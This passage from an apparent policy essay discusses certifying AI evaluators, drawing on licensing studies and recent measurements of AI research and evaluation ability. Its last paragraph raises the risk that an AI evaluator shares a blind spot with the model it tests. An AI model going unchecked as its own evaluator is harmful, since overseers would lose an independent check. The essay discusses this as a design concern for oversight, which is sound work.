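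Two versions a year may even be too few. METR (2026) reported in February that models already solved so many of the tasks in its newly expanded set that it could hardly use the set to compare them. The statistics in the exam go out of date more slowly, so the certifier could renew the two parts separately, perhaps every five years for the exam and every year or two for a short practical.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a more flexible rule for audits, under which findings carry explicit conditions and lapse automatically once those conditions no longer hold. The rule could also work for people: an evaluator's certificate could name the type of system it covers, such as agents that use a computer, and lapse when evaluators no longer test that type in the same way.

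### Does licensing improve quality?

The evidence from other occupations is mixed. *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?* (Kleiner and Kudrle, 2000) compared the teeth of new US Air Force recruits who had grown up in states with strict or lenient rules for dentists. Stricter rules raised prices but did not lead to better teeth. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) studied a website where people hire tradespeople for home improvements. Customers cared much more about prices and reviews than about licences, and stricter state licensing was associated with higher prices but not with more satisfied customers.

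Midwife licensing is the best counterexample. American states and cities began to license midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) used these differences in timing and found that licensing reduced deaths among mothers by roughly 7%.

The difference probably comes from each occupation's starting point. Many midwives had no formal training, doctors already knew how to prevent some of the deaths, and families could not judge a midwife's skill beforehand. Dentists already had to meet a high minimum standard, which the stricter states only raised. Like those families, a hospital that buys an AI evaluation can't judge its quality, which is a reason to have some kind of requirement. But AI safety has fewer proven practices to require than midwifery had, and that is a reason not to make the requirement a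 licence.

### Four ways to attach the requirement

| Approach | Main cost | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary credential | About $510 per candidate, by the estimate above | Hardly anyone takes it |
| Condition of public contracts or grants | Bidders' fees and training, which they add to their prices | A certified person signs the bid and others do the work |
| Marker on degrees | Lecturers' time, and outside examiners | It shows what a university taught, not what a graduate can do |
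| Legal licence | A regulator, enforcement, and higher prices for evaluations | It keeps out competent people and may exempt the staff who matter most |

A voluntary credential is the easiest to start and to correct, because nobody loses a job over an early mistake in the pass mark. It would also give the certifier the pilot data it needs. The low uptake of Britain's cybersecurity titles suggests that a voluntary credential would not be enough by itself.

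A government that pays for model evaluations could create demand for certified evaluators by requiring each team to have them read the transcripts and sign the findings. It could also repeat a sample of the tests itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends writing audit requirements into public procurement, with the strictest ones for areas such as health and defence. Small firms would find the requirement hardest to meet, so the government could pay for their staff's first attempt at certification.

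A marker on degrees reaches people before they look for work. A department could put one of the six practical tests into each of six existing courses, with an outside examiner grading a sample. The marker would mean more if the certifier withdrew it when too many graduates later failed the entry-level test. This approach would be slow, since students who started such a degree in 2027 would mostly graduate in 2030 or 2031.

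Errors in the test do the most harm when it is used for licensing. The 60 competent people who fail in the example above could still work under a voluntary scheme, but a licence would bar them from a field that is short of experienced staff. If it exempted people who work inside AI companies, a licence might also miss the people it is meant to cover, as the American one for software engineers did.

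Public contracts look like the best place to introduce a competency requirement, with the voluntary credential serving as evidence of competency. The degree marker could follow once the tests are stable. A licence would make sense only after several years of results had shown that certified evaluators find faults that others miss.

### Is there enough agreed knowledge to test?

The lack of agreed knowledge matters less for testing a model than for making it safe. Nobody defends training a model on the test data, and the margin of error on 16 successes in 40 runs can be calculated with standard statistics.

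A certifier can also test each item by having two experienced examiners separately mark the same 50 answers. If they often disagree, the item isn't ready. This rule will favour narrow technical questions over questions that test the judgement senior evaluators need most, which is another reason to certify only the entry level for now.

### Would it shut out unusual people?

Some of the best people in the field have had unusual careers, and a competency requirement could easily turn into a demand for a particular degree. INAB's definition of competence helps avoid this because it allows a certifier to admit a self-taught programmer who can do the tasks. The fee also matters, as does whether people can take the test outside London or San Francisco.

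None of this helps a talented researcher who is unwilling to take exams. The best way to protect them is to limit the requirement to work that other people have to rely on, such as an evaluation that a regulator will use, and to keep exploratory research open to anyone.

### What is left to test when AI does the work?

The most serious objection is that AI systems already do much of this job. In METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. The length of task that models can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would double about seven times during a two-year certificate in programming experiments.

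Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether models are also good at deciding which experiments to run. In TasteVal, the model proposes experiments and a separate coding agent, the same one in every run, carries them out. At least two experts attempted each task under the same conditions, without AI help in designing experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best expert's score with less than half the computing time, and each run cost about $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency estimate is imprecise, and Opus 5.5 could be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37 times as efficient as the experts.

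People were still better at judging whether a result was real. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. TasteVal's tasks also came with a clear rule for scoring progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid that rule on four tasks, two models became about half as efficient, though four tasks are too few to rule out chance. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities usually have to invent their own scoring, so TasteVal probably overstates how much of their work a model could take over.

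METR tested a task even closer to the evaluator's job by having models design new evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, states that METR's staff considered none of them useful. It also states that newer models such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The two statements are hard to reconcile, but the second suggests that test design could become routine work for AI before a certificate issued today expires.

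OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that AI agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours by themselves in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the work of writing code for the systems that run finished models. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, work that looks complete can still contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

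These findings affect how a certifier should run the test more than which competencies it should cover. Candidates should use AI, because evaluators do, but they should all use the same model. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a program run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. An exam that let candidates bring their own tools would partly measure their budgets, since OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October and the heaviest users about ten times as much.

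The certifier could also divide the work as TasteVal does, with the candidate describing each experiment and a fixed AI agent writing the code, so that the marks reflected judgement. The examiners would plant errors in some of the agent's reports, such as an improvement that disappears when the experiment is repeated. At the end, the candidate would spend 20 minutes without AI explaining which results they believed and why. The main extra work would be running a new pilot and setting a new pass mark whenever the model changed.

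If models eventually do all six tasks better than people, most of the test will become pointless, and a yearly job analysis should show the certifier which items to drop. The certifier should drop the items on broken results and uncertainty last, because an AI evaluator might share a blind spot with the model it is testing, especially if the same company trained both, and a person has to be able to notice that.
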